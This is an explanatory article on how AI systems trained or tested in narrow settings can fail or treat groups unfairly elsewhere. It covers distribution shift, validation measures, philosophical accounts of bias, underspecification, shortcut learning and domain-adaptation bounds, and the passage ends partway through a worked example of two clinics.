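# Bias from narrow deployment contexts: why a system trained or used in limited settings cannot be assumed to generalise

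## What does it mean for a setting to make an AI system biased?

Bias from narrow deployment contexts is unfair treatment that arises when people use an AI system in circumstances unlike those in which its makers built and tested it. A program that reads X-rays may do well at the university hospital that supplied its data but miss more disease at a clinic with older scanners and poorer patients. A tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend may misjudge people in a county its makers never studied. The "setting", or "deployment context", includes the people, place, time, equipment, task and working practices around the system. Statisticians study how predictions change with the setting, while philosophers, lawyers and sociologists study when the result wrongs somebody, and the two groups often mean different things by "bias".

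### From training data to use

Most AI systems today are built with machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule for making predictions by using past examples, rather than following a rule written by a programmer. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates the process with an imaginary lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The lender has records of 1,000 people, each containing facts such as income, occupation and existing debts, and a label that states whether the person repaid. The lender's engineers use 600 records for training, in which software adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. They use another 100 to choose among versions of the model. They keep the last 300 unused until the end, when they measure how well the chosen model predicts those labels.

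Testing a model on held-back data helps show whether it has merely memorised its training examples. It does little to show whether the model will work in a different setting, because the 300 test records came from the same source as the 600 training records. A good score supports predictions about further records from that source. Once the lender uses the model, applicants may live in another state or apply during a recession. Suresh and Guttag call the people in the data the development sample and the people the model is later used on the use population, and they point out that nothing guarantees the two will be similar.

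Medical statisticians therefore distinguish two kinds of test. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines internal validation as measuring a model on people from the same population as the training data, and external validation as measuring it on people from a different location, period or setting. Testing on the lender's 300 records amounts to internal validation.

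### Distribution shift

Statistically, a setting is a distribution, P(x, y), which describes how often each input x (an image, a set of symptoms) occurs with each outcome y (a pedestrian, a diagnosis). Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution the training data came from and the distribution of the cases the system is used on. P(x, y) equals P(x) · P(y | x), which combines how common each input is with how likely each outcome is given that input. It also equals P(y) · P(x | y), which combines how common each outcome is with how likely each input is given that outcome. The standard names for types of shift depend on which of these factors changes.

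In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then run at night. A pedestrian at night still counts as a pedestrian, but the images differ in brightness and contrast from those used in training.

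Label shift is a change in how often an outcome occurs, without a change in what each outcome looks like. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of an illness that becomes more common over the year while its symptoms stay the same.

Concept shift is a change in what an input means. The same chapter gives the example of soft drink names, which vary by region in the United States. A customer who asks for a "coke" may want one particular brand in one city and any fizzy drink in another, so a program that learned to take orders in the first city would get orders wrong in the second.

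In practice, moving a system to a new setting mixes these forms. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared six collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and found statistically significant differences in the images and the frequency of disease. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 38.6 per cent of the images from Stanford and 5.9 per cent of those from Alicante.

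### The measures

One example can introduce most of the measures researchers use to describe such changes. Van Calster and colleagues use ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it from the records of 5,909 patients who joined their studies between 1999 and 2012. Researchers later tested it on 894 women from 2015 to 2019, 434 of whom had cancer. If doctors treat any estimate of 10 per cent or more as a warning, the model flags 578 women, 414 with cancer and 164 without. Of the 316 women it does not flag, 20 have cancer.

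| Measure | Meaning | ADNEX in the later study |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the system flags | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged | 296 of 460, or 64% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that are true cases | 414 of 578, or 72% |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Probability that a random true case scores above a random non-case; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | 0.91 |
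| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | 23% more cancers than the model predicted |

The last two rows show why a single performance measure is never enough. ADNEX ranked the women well, but its probabilities were too low in the later group. AUC depends only on the ranking. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing all of the model's estimates by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

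Positive predictive value has a different weakness, because it depends on how common the disease is. Almost half of the 894 women had cancer, and 72 per cent of the model's warnings were right. If the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 5 per cent of tumours are malignant, then among 1,000 women it would flag about 48 of the 50 with cancer and about 339 of the 950 without. Only about 12 per cent of its warnings would be right. This drop would be due to label shift, since neither the model nor the disease would have changed.

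All of these measures describe a whole population, so they can look good even when a system performs badly for one group. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, an article on exporting AI models to the Global South, points out that doctors act at one chosen threshold, and that the AUC does not show whether errors at that threshold fall equally on different groups. A fairness gap is the difference between groups in a given measure, such as sensitivity. Yang and colleagues measured the gap in missed illnesses, the error most likely to hurt a patient, and found differences between age groups as large as 30 per cent.

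### Bias as unfairness in use

This leaves the question of when a gap or a drop in accuracy counts as bias. Later writers usually start from the account in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. They call a computer system biased when it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair, on their account, when it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or imposes a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

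Their example is a program that gives credit ratings. If it marks down people who have repeatedly failed to pay their debts, it discriminates on reasonable grounds. If it marks down people with ethnic surnames, it is biased. If a random glitch spoils the record of one person with such a surname, that person has suffered an injustice, but the program is only unreliable, since the next glitch could affect anybody.

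Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from attitudes and institutions that existed before the system, which its makers built into it knowingly or not. Technical bias comes from technical limits. For example, a travel agent's small screen shows only a few flights at a time, so the airlines on later screens lose business. Emergent bias appears only once the system is in use, because the users, the population or the state of knowledge differ from what the designers assumed. A cash machine with long written instructions, for instance, is convenient in most districts but hard to use in one where many people cannot read.

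Their case of the residency match shows emergent bias in its purest form. In the United States a central computer program assigns new medical graduates to their first hospital posts. Applicants rank hospitals, hospitals rank applicants, and the program works out who goes where. The scheme dates from the early 1950s, when few women studied medicine and few applicants were married to each other. A couple's wishes do not fit into two separate lists, because two middling posts in one city may suit them far better than two excellent posts a thousand miles apart. As more women entered medicine, more couples came to the match, and a procedure built around single applicants put them at a disadvantage. The bias did not need a new line of code, only a new population of applicants. (One could reply that the designers' indifference to couples already reflected an assumption about who becomes a doctor,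 in which case some of the bias was preexisting. The categories overlap.)

In their other case, the population stays the same but the users change. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of the 1981 law on British citizenship into rules that a computer could apply. A user answers questions about a person's birth and parents, and the program determines whether that person is a citizen. Where the law is vague, the program gives a qualified answer that leaves the user to judge the condition, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Sergot and colleagues left out case law, ran a limited number of tests, and wrote that they had never intended to make "a fully functional system".

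An immigration lawyer can treat an answer from such a program as a starting point, but an adviser without legal training may treat it as final and send away someone with a good claim. Friedman and Nissenbaum count this as emergent bias because it arises from a mismatch between the expertise the design assumes and the expertise its users have, and it harms the applicant. The program can also illustrate preexisting bias. Under the Act, a woman was the mother of all her children, but a man was the father only of his legitimate ones, and a faithful translation of the law reproduces that rule.

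### Later vocabularies

Machine learning changed these questions because the designers' assumptions are now largely implicit in the training data. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Danks and London (2017), starts from an older, more neutral sense of "bias" as any deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, legal or moral, and a system can meet one while violating another.

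Danks and London describe five sources of bias, two of which concern the setting. Training data bias arises when the data misrepresent the circumstances the makers intend the system for. Transfer context bias arises when somebody uses the system outside those circumstances. They imagine a self-driving car that is meant for the whole United States but trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The car may learn local driving customs and apply them everywhere, which is training data bias. If the makers had trained it properly for the whole country and someone then used it in Britain, where people drive on the left, the failure would be transfer context bias. Their subtler example is a healthcare AI system that moves from a research hospital to a rural clinic and keeps allocating care as if the clinic had the hospital's resources.

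Suresh and Guttag classify sources of harm by the stage of work at which they arise. Representation bias occurs when the development sample contains too few people from some group, and the model then serves that group badly. Data from Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. Evaluation bias occurs when the test data also contain too few of these people, so nobody notices the problem. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of two common collections of test images for facial analysis, so a system could fail on most of them and still score well. Deployment bias occurs when people use a model in a way that doesn't match the problem it was built to solve. Some courts, for instance, have used scores meant to predict a future crime to help set the length of a sentence.

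They also distinguish harms that narrow data does not cause. In one of their stories, a researcher finds that a model misses heart attacks in women, adds more records of women, and sees it improve. A colleague finds that a hiring model underrates women and also adds more records of women, but sees no change, because the model learned from prejudiced ratings and the new records contain the same prejudice.

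The rural clinic shows how the vocabularies differ. For Danks and London, the type of bias behind the system's failure there depends on what its makers intended. It is transfer context bias if they meant the system only for research hospitals, and training data bias if they meant it for all clinics. Suresh and Guttag can call it representation bias in either case, because they compare the data with the people the system is actually used on. Friedman and Nissenbaum would ask whether the clinic's patients lose something on unreasonable grounds.

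Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, doubt that we should look for the source of this bias in data at all. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages the habit because predicting loan default and predicting reoffending look like the same mathematical task. The "portability trap" is the mistake of moving a solution from one social context to another without seeing that it may mislead or do harm there. This can happen even within one field, since two court jurisdictions may have local concerns about fairness that are too different for the same system to suit both. Selbst and colleagues add that the statistical methods for adapting a model to a new place describe the change only as a shift in P(x, y), which leaves out most of what makes one society unlike another. They cite the anthropologist Madeleine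 Akrich, who studied French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa. The engineers had considered electrical standards but not how villagers might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for power.

This argument rests on concepts and case studies, and in places it goes too far. Selbst and colleagues write that moving a system to another context will always disrupt the outcomes its designers intended. Yet Yang and colleagues found at least one task, detecting fluid around the lungs, in which the models with small gaps between age groups at the original hospital also had small gaps elsewhere. Selbst and colleagues could answer that equal error rates are a narrow notion of fairness, and that what a hospital does with a warning matters just as much. That is a fair reply, but it means that the portability trap is a reason to examine each move and can't be used to predict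 the result.

### When a failure is only an error

Calling the Pittsburgh car "biased" is an incomplete description, because the car may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh traffic but has a good deal relative to traffic across the whole country. Danks and London conclude that an accusation of bias is uninformative unless it specifies the standard. Even when the standard is specified, deviating from it is not necessarily unfair, since a car may brake equally badly for everyone in Phoenix.

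On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the auditing office of the US Congress, engineers had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to run for only a few hours before moving to another site. At Dhahran it faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound, and it had been running in one place for over 100 hours. The system counted time in tenths of a second, and its computer lost a little precision when it converted that count for use in tracking. The resulting error grew from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to about a third of a second after a hundred hours, by which time the radar was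 searching some 687 metres from the right place.

This system worked in the setting its designers had in mind and failed, predictably and fatally, in another. Friedman and Nissenbaum discuss the error and decline to call it bias because it was not unfair, though it was systematic. Danks and London use the word neutrally, so in their terms the error would count as transfer context bias, a departure from a standard of performance outside the intended context. The two verdicts are consistent because they use "bias" in different senses. From here on, "bias" has the narrower sense of systematic and unfair disadvantage.

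In this sense, a failure to generalise becomes a bias when it systematically harms some people who have as much claim to good treatment as others. A camera that works poorly in dim light is merely defective if everyone passes it equally often by day and by night. But if a factory uses the same camera to record who is late, and migrants work the night shift, they will lose pay because of the same defect. A higher error rate for one group does not prove unfairness, since a disease, for example, may be inherently harder to detect in older people. The difference still needs to be justified, and a lack of data is a weak justification if the developers could have collected it.

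### The system's bias or the user's

If a system is biased because someone used it in a setting it wasn't intended for, one may want to blame that person rather than the system. Danks and London concede that transfer context bias is arguably "user bias". Sergot and colleagues could fairly say that they had warned their readers.

The difficulty is that the maker decides what counts as the intended use, and can declare it late. If the manufacturer of the Pittsburgh car had printed "for Pittsburgh only" on the sales contract, every accident in Ohio would have been the driver's fault rather than a fault in the data, but the people on the road would have suffered just the same. Danks and London see only a fine line between the two sources of bias. A stated limit can also be too vague to follow. Four days before the attack on Dhahran, the Patriot's project office warned users that "very long run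 times" could throw off the targeting, but GAO notes that the office did not specify how long. Officials had assumed that nobody would run a battery for that long.

Friedman and Nissenbaum avoid the dilemma by treating bias as a feature of a system in use, which includes the program, its users and the circumstances. This seems better because it separates the question of whether people suffer systematic and unfair disadvantage from the question of who is responsible for it. Responsibility depends partly on the maker's warnings, the buyer's knowledge and the ease of checking. Friedman and Nissenbaum advised designers to state the limits on a system's proper use, and this separation also explains why they did not think such a statement removes the bias.

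### Unfairness and ignorance

Saying that a system "may not work elsewhere" can mean that restricted settings lead to unfair outcomes, or that nobody knows how the system will behave in situations it has not met. The Patriot at Dhahran is a case of ignorance without unfairness. The hiring model trained on prejudiced ratings may behave as expected in every office in the country and still be unfair in all of them.

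Evidence that a model stays accurate in new settings may therefore not show that it treats groups fairly there. When Yang and colleagues tested their chest X-ray models on images from other hospitals, the models that had been more accurate on images from their training hospitals were consistently more accurate on the new ones too. But in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, models with smaller fairness gaps at the training hospitals tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) sets out a formal connection between the two problems. If a model's predictions have the same error rates in every environment, they satisfy a fairness condition called equalized odds, with environments in place of social groups. But a model could have the same error rates in every hospital and still make most of its errors on women within each one.

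A system's ignorance about a new setting is harder to fix than unfairness, because no amount of data from the old setting can fully remove it. *Environment and Distribution Shift* shows this with an extreme case. A program that tells cats from dogs is used in a new setting where the pictures are the same but people have swapped the two words. Every answer that used to be right is now wrong, but neither the old data nor the new pictures, without their labels, could reveal the change. Any prediction about a new setting therefore rests on some assumption about how it resembles the old one.

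## Why does success in one setting not show that a system will work in another?

When people move an AI system to a new place, they usually rely on an argument that nobody writes down:

1. The system did well on the cases its makers tested.
2. The new cases resemble the tested ones in every respect that affects its performance.
3. Therefore the system will do well on the new cases.

Test results support only the first line. The second line, the similarity premise, is a claim about the new setting and needs separate evidence.

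Random sampling provides that evidence for further cases from the same source. Suppose the imaginary lender's model predicted 90 per cent of the 300 held-back records correctly. If the engineers picked those records at random, the model's accuracy on all such records is probably between about 87 and 93 per cent. With 30,000 test records, the range would be less than one percentage point wide, but it would still apply only to that lender's records.

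Random splitting can also hide a fault in a model. If a hospital's staff put a sticker on the X-rays of their sickest patients, a random split sends stickered images into both the training data and the test data, so a model that only looks for stickers passes the test. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, warn that a model can do well in this way without the competence people attribute to it.

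### Green, grue and the next case

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic demonstration that past success alone never settles what to expect next. Suppose every emerald examined before some time t is green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t is therefore also grue, so the same observations fit the claim that all emeralds are grue, which implies that the first emerald examined after t will be blue. Examining another million green emeralds before t would not help, because each would also be grue.

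Success on an AI test can fit several descriptions that people actually believe, unlike the claim that emeralds are grue. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores well on legal questions that come with the relevant texts. The model could be described as succeeding at general legal reasoning, at answering questions from supplied texts, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions may fit every question in the test, but they lead to different predictions about how the model will do when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires it to find the current law. Adding more questions written under the same rules may not help show which description is right.

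Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have used successfully in past predictions, which favours "green" over "grue". This helps less with AI, because the successful predictions that used a term like "legal reasoning" were about people. Someone who passes a law exam can usually look up a statute too, but we can't assume the same of a program.

*The Material Theory of Induction at the Frontiers of Science* (Peden, 2020) discusses a different answer, from the philosopher John D. Norton. He argues that background knowledge of local regularities justifies a reasonable inference from a sample, because those regularities make the sample likely to represent the target. For example, knowledge of anatomy and of how X-rays pass through water gives us a reason to expect fluid around the lungs to look much the same in California and Spain. We have no comparable reason to expect two hospitals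 to use the same stickers. Critics object that induction sometimes seems reasonable even where nobody has such knowledge. That may be a serious problem at the frontiers of physics, but it matters less for hospitals and courts, where somebody generally knows a good deal about the equipment, the people and the local habits.

### When two sound studies do not add up

The case for using a system often joins several inferences, each supported by a separate study. Reynolds argues that two well-supported inferences need not form a well-supported chain. Suppose that in one study, a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when the texts are supplied with the question. In another, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in memos from an application that searches a legal database. Together these results seem to support relying on the memos, but both can be correct while one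 memo in five is defective. This would happen if the application overlooked a decisive case in a fifth of its searches and nothing in the memo revealed the omission. Neither study would detect the problem, because the first did not test searching and the second counted only invented citations.

Combining findings can lead to a false conclusion even when the studies match. In another of Reynolds's examples, two studies use the same systems, requests and definition of a defective draft. One finds that systems with higher test scores produce fewer defective drafts, and the other finds that reviewers catch 90 per cent of defective drafts overall. Suppose the high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts in every hundred, mostly with omissions that are hard to notice, and reviewers catch 5 of them. The low-scoring system produces 40 in every hundred, all with invented citations, and reviewers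 catch every one. Reviewers have then caught 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. Applying that average to each system predicts that reviewers will miss one defective draft from the high-scoring system and four from the other. They actually miss five and none, so the system with the better test score leads to worse finished work.

Reynolds also cites the real case of legal research tools that companies advertised as free of "hallucination" (false or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on authoritative databases. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries for two leading products.

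A law firm can avoid the chain of inference from the test by checking a sample of its own finished memos. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study replaces that inference. The firm no longer needs to know whether the model is good at legal reasoning in general, and it may never find out.

### The extrapolator's circle

The natural way to support the similarity premise is to compare the two settings, but the philosopher Daniel Steel identified a difficulty with this, called the extrapolator's circle. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes Steel's running example, in which researchers use animal studies of aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, to draw conclusions about human cancer. Rats are a good guide only if the poison acts on rats and people in the same way. To establish that, researchers would have to know how it acts on people, and they would then have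 little need for the rat studies.

More sophisticated statistics do not necessarily help. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that economists' recent methods for applying experimental results to another population fall into the same circle, because they require so much knowledge of that population. A hospital considering a model built elsewhere faces a similar problem. The surest way to find out whether its patients are similar enough is to run the model on a few hundred of their images with reliable diagnoses, but that would already test whether the model works there.

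According to a University of Pittsburgh profile, Steel's solution relies on knowledge of mechanisms and the factors that can interfere with them. If researchers know the steps by which a poison causes cancer in rats, they can concentrate on the steps at which people are likely to differ. Similarly, if a hospital knew that a model relied on, for example, the sharpness of the lung's edge, it could check whether its own scanners show that edge clearly. But developers often do not know which features a neural network relies on.

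The circle is also less of a problem when it is easier to find evidence that two settings are similar than to find out directly whether the system works in the new one. For example, a phone call can establish that two hospitals own the same make of scanner. This makes it more probable, though not certain, that the hospitals are similar in the ways that matter.

### Many models behind one score

Machine learning has a problem similar to Goodman's riddle. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training setting. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, although they may behave differently in other settings.

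Suppose, for example, that a model judges photographs of the retina by two features, the visible damage x₁ and a tint x₂ that the camera adds to damaged areas. Its score is a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂, where a is set by training. If the two features are always equal in the training data, every value of a gives the same scores, so the data give no reason to prefer one value to another. With a new camera that adds no tint, x₂ is zero and the score becomes a·x₁. A model with a = 1 still works perfectly, but one with a = 0 gives every patient a score of zero. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that when two accounts agree on all the observable evidence, more observations of the same kind cannot show which is right.

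Which solution a model learns often depends on chance. Neural network training usually starts from random numbers and uses the examples in random order, both of which depend on a starting value called the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained medical imaging models that differed only in their seeds. The models had equivalent scores on ordinary test data, but their performance diverged on retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from training. Models for skin conditions also varied in how well they handled different skin types. An arbitrary seed can therefore affect which patients a model serves worst.

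A shortcut, unlike underspecification, is a feature that predicts the answer in the training setting but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. Such a model would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Similarly, doctors mark suspicious moles with surgical ink before removing them, so a model can learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer.

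When a task is underspecified, a model can fit the training data equally well using the right feature or the wrong one, so some models may learn the right one by luck. A shortcut is a wrong feature that helps the model fit the data, so a model that ignored it would score worse in the test. Choosing the model with the highest test score does not protect against underspecification and can favour models that rely on shortcuts.

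### A ceiling on the error elsewhere

Mathematicians have worked out what one would need to know to guarantee good performance in a new setting. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a model h that assigns each case to one of two classes. They call the old setting the source, S, and the new one the target, T. Leaving aside a correction for limited samples, their main result is:

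ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the model's error rate in the new setting, and ε_S(h), which an ordinary test estimates, is its error rate in the old one.

The divergence, d(S, T), measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings, based on how often models of the kind in use disagree with each other. Any two models that the training method could have produced have a rate of disagreement in each setting. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any such pair. Researchers can estimate it without diagnoses or other labels from the new setting. In practice, they can approximate a measure of this kind by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The more accurate the classifier, the greater the estimated divergence.

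The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the two settings that any single model of this kind could achieve. If λ is large, no such model does well in both settings, so training on the old setting alone cannot be expected to produce a good model for the new one.

The proof compares h with this best joint model, h*. In the new setting, h's error is at most h*'s error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the old setting by at most half the divergence. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate no higher than the sum of their errors. Adding these up gives the bound. For example, if h's error in the old setting is 5 per cent, half the divergence is 10 percentage points and λ is 4 points, its error in the new setting is at most 19 per cent.

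Calculating λ requires correct labels from the new setting, which the user lacks. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small and explain why this is plausible in their examples. People generally agree on what counts as spam, and a noun in a newspaper is usually still a noun in a novel. The assumption fails for the program used in a setting where the words for cats and dogs were swapped. Its error in the original setting could be zero, and the divergence is zero because the pictures are the same. But every model that is right in one setting is wrong in the other, so λ is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100 per cent, which is what occurs.

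Ben-David and other colleagues proved in 2010 that no method can do without these assumptions. Without labels from the new setting, neither similar inputs alone nor the existence of a model that works in both settings is enough to guarantee success. The swapped words illustrate the first point. For the second, imagine training data that contain only adults, and two models that agree about every adult but give opposite answers about every child. One of them is right about everyone, so λ is zero, but the data on adults cannot show which one. This holds even if the true relation between symptoms and disease is the same for everyone, so assuming pure covariate shift does not remove the problem.

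The bound is an upper limit, so the actual error may be far lower. Like other measures of a whole population, it can also be low even when the error rate in one group is high.

### Rare cases and absent cases

The children in that example were outside the support of the training data, meaning the range of cases the data cover. This is different from being rare. If one patient in a thousand has an artificial heart valve, a hospital that collects 100,000 X-rays will have about 100 images of such patients, and it can get more by continuing to collect. A hospital that sends all these patients elsewhere will never have any. Statisticians can also give rare cases more weight during training, but they cannot do this for cases that are missing from the data.

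Outside the range of its training data, a model's predictions depend on the form its makers chose for it, such as a straight line or a curve. Children grow about 6 centimetres a year between the ages of four and ten, and a straight line describes their heights quite well. Extended to the age of 40, the same line predicts people more than three metres tall. A curve that levels off might fit the children equally well and give sensible adult heights, but the children's data would give no reason to choose it over the line. Khosrowi's *What's successful extrapolation* distinguishes extending a trend beyond the existing data, as in this example, from carrying a claim over to a new domain. Moving an AI system to a new setting may involve both.

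Even under the standard statistical definition of sample bias, the target population may include people whom the training data could never have contained. Mohri defines this bias as a covariate shift in which every kind of case in the training data can also occur in the target population, but not necessarily the reverse.

Good results on a handful of rare cases can also be misleading. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested methods for removing shortcuts from image models. In most of its datasets, each rare group had only two examples in the data used to choose among the corrected models. Accuracy on that data greatly overestimated accuracy on the final test, and was sometimes misleading about which version was best. This is partly luck, because a model that guesses between two answers gets both examples right a quarter of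 the time, so among 20 independent guessers at least one will almost certainly look perfect. More examples of the rare group would reduce this problem.

A dataset does not always show whether a missing kind of case is rare or was excluded. A random sample of 3,000 records, for example, has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no one with a condition that affects one person in a thousand. To tell the difference, one has to know how the data were collected. Images are harder to judge because no two X-rays are identical, so every new one differs from the training data in some respect. Whether a child's chest counts as a smaller adult chest or as something new depends on which features matter, which is again a version of Goodman's problem.

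### Accuracy on the line

Despite these arguments, a model's score in its training setting has been an excellent guide to its score elsewhere in many experiments. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and compared more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on data from its training setting and from a different one, then plotted the two scores against each other on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. In many cases the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". The table gives R², the share of the variation in one score that the line accounts for.

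| Task and change of setting | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of objects; a new collection made in a similar way (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Larger photographs; a new collection made in a similar way (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images; later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs; cameras in new places, models first trained on other images | 66 | 0.881 |
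| The same wildlife task, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

This is strong evidence that a model's success in its training setting helps predict its success elsewhere. It also counts against the simple view that the models with the best scores have relied most on shortcuts specific to the training setting and will therefore do worst outside it.

Even a model on the line can lose a lot of accuracy in the new setting, and many did. The line makes this loss predictable, but *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) points out that calculating the line requires labelled cases from the new setting. Researchers can partly get around this by measuring how often pairs of models agree, which requires no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate of agreement follows the same one. Agreement follows no line where accuracy follows none, so the method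 can also give some warning that it will not work.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including one in detecting breast cancer in images of tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy at the hospitals that had supplied the data, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than chance, to 95 per cent. The change came largely from differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. Artificially varying the training images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

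Later work has tried to explain when the correlation between accuracy in the original setting and accuracy elsewhere fails. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the correct label. When they also corrupted labels with a probability of one half and let the models memorise them all, models with higher accuracy in the original setting had lower accuracy elsewhere. The usual positive relation returned with correct labels, and a weaker one remained when the models did not fully memorise the corrupted labels. This is probably because a model can fit a wrong label only by using irrelevant details, which change with the setting. In a simpler simulation, adding more data with some wrong labels improved accuracy in the original setting but reduced it elsewhere. Corrupting labels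 at a rate of one half is extreme, so the satellite experiment shows that the relation can reverse, but not that it often does.

A more general explanation is the choice of tests. If a shortcut remains valid in the new setting, models that use it will do better in both settings, and accuracy in one will rise linearly with accuracy in the other. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most standard tests are like this, so they cannot show whether a model depends on harmful shortcuts. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* similarly concludes that the linear relationship disappears when a misleading correlation reverses or becomes much weaker in the new setting. The relationship is therefore not good evidence that shortcuts are harmless. But these findings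 do not establish how often shortcuts fail in ordinary use, because neither the tests chosen because shortcuts fail in them nor the tests chosen without such failures are a random sample of the world.

Averages may also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The models' accuracy on the original collections and their accuracy on the whole new collection had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for images on which this relation reversed, and found a subset of 55,000, or 77 per cent of the new collection, with a correlation of −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs and the central chest.

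The evidence suggests that the reversal is not just an artefact of the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the researchers checked their selection on models that had played no part in it. In a set of sketches of objects, the largest comparable subset was only 6 per cent of the total, so the search does not find a large reversal everywhere. The chest X-ray result still needs care, because a correlation measures how regular a relation is and gives little information about its size. Better models may have lost a little accuracy on the 77 per cent and gained much more on the rest. The search also needed correct labels from the new collection, so a hospital could not use it before gathering its own.

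Methods that forecast a model's accuracy from unlabelled data are least reliable where shortcuts do the most damage. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when the mix of groups changes and group membership is strongly tied to a misleading feature. The methods ranked models reasonably well when images were divided by category, without such a feature, with average rank correlations between about 0.64 and 0.79.

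### What "cannot be assumed" claims

Success in one setting is not enough evidence that a system will work in another, but it is not evidence that the system will fail there either. If a model has been tested only on adults, neither its developer nor a critic can tell from those results whether it works on children.

The claim also does not demand certainty, which no inference about new cases could provide. Reynolds names four common sources of support for such an inference: cases sampled from the new setting, deliberate changes to features that might matter, background knowledge, and repetition at new sites or in new periods. Accuracy on the line belongs with the last. It gives a hospital that knows nothing else some reason to prefer the model with the higher score in the original setting. But that score is weak evidence that either model is good enough to use on the hospital's patients,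 as the tissue images show.

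## How does a change of setting turn into unequal treatment?

A model that loses accuracy in a new setting may lose it equally for everyone. The loss becomes unequal when the new setting differs from the old one more for some people than for others. This can happen even if the model is unchanged and has no information about anyone's group.

### One detector, two clinics

Imagine a program that looks for a lung disease on X-rays. It catches 95 per cent of severe cases and 60 per cent of mild ones, whoever the patient is. Hospital A treats two groups of patients, and 80 per cent of the cases in each group are severe. The program's sensitivity is therefore the same for both:

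0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%

The program then moves to clinic B. The first group's cases there are also 80 per cent severe, so its sensitivity stays at 88 per cent. Only 30 per cent of the second group's cases are severe, perhaps because a local charity sends its members for an X-ray at the first cough. For them, sensitivity falls:

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60% = 70.5%

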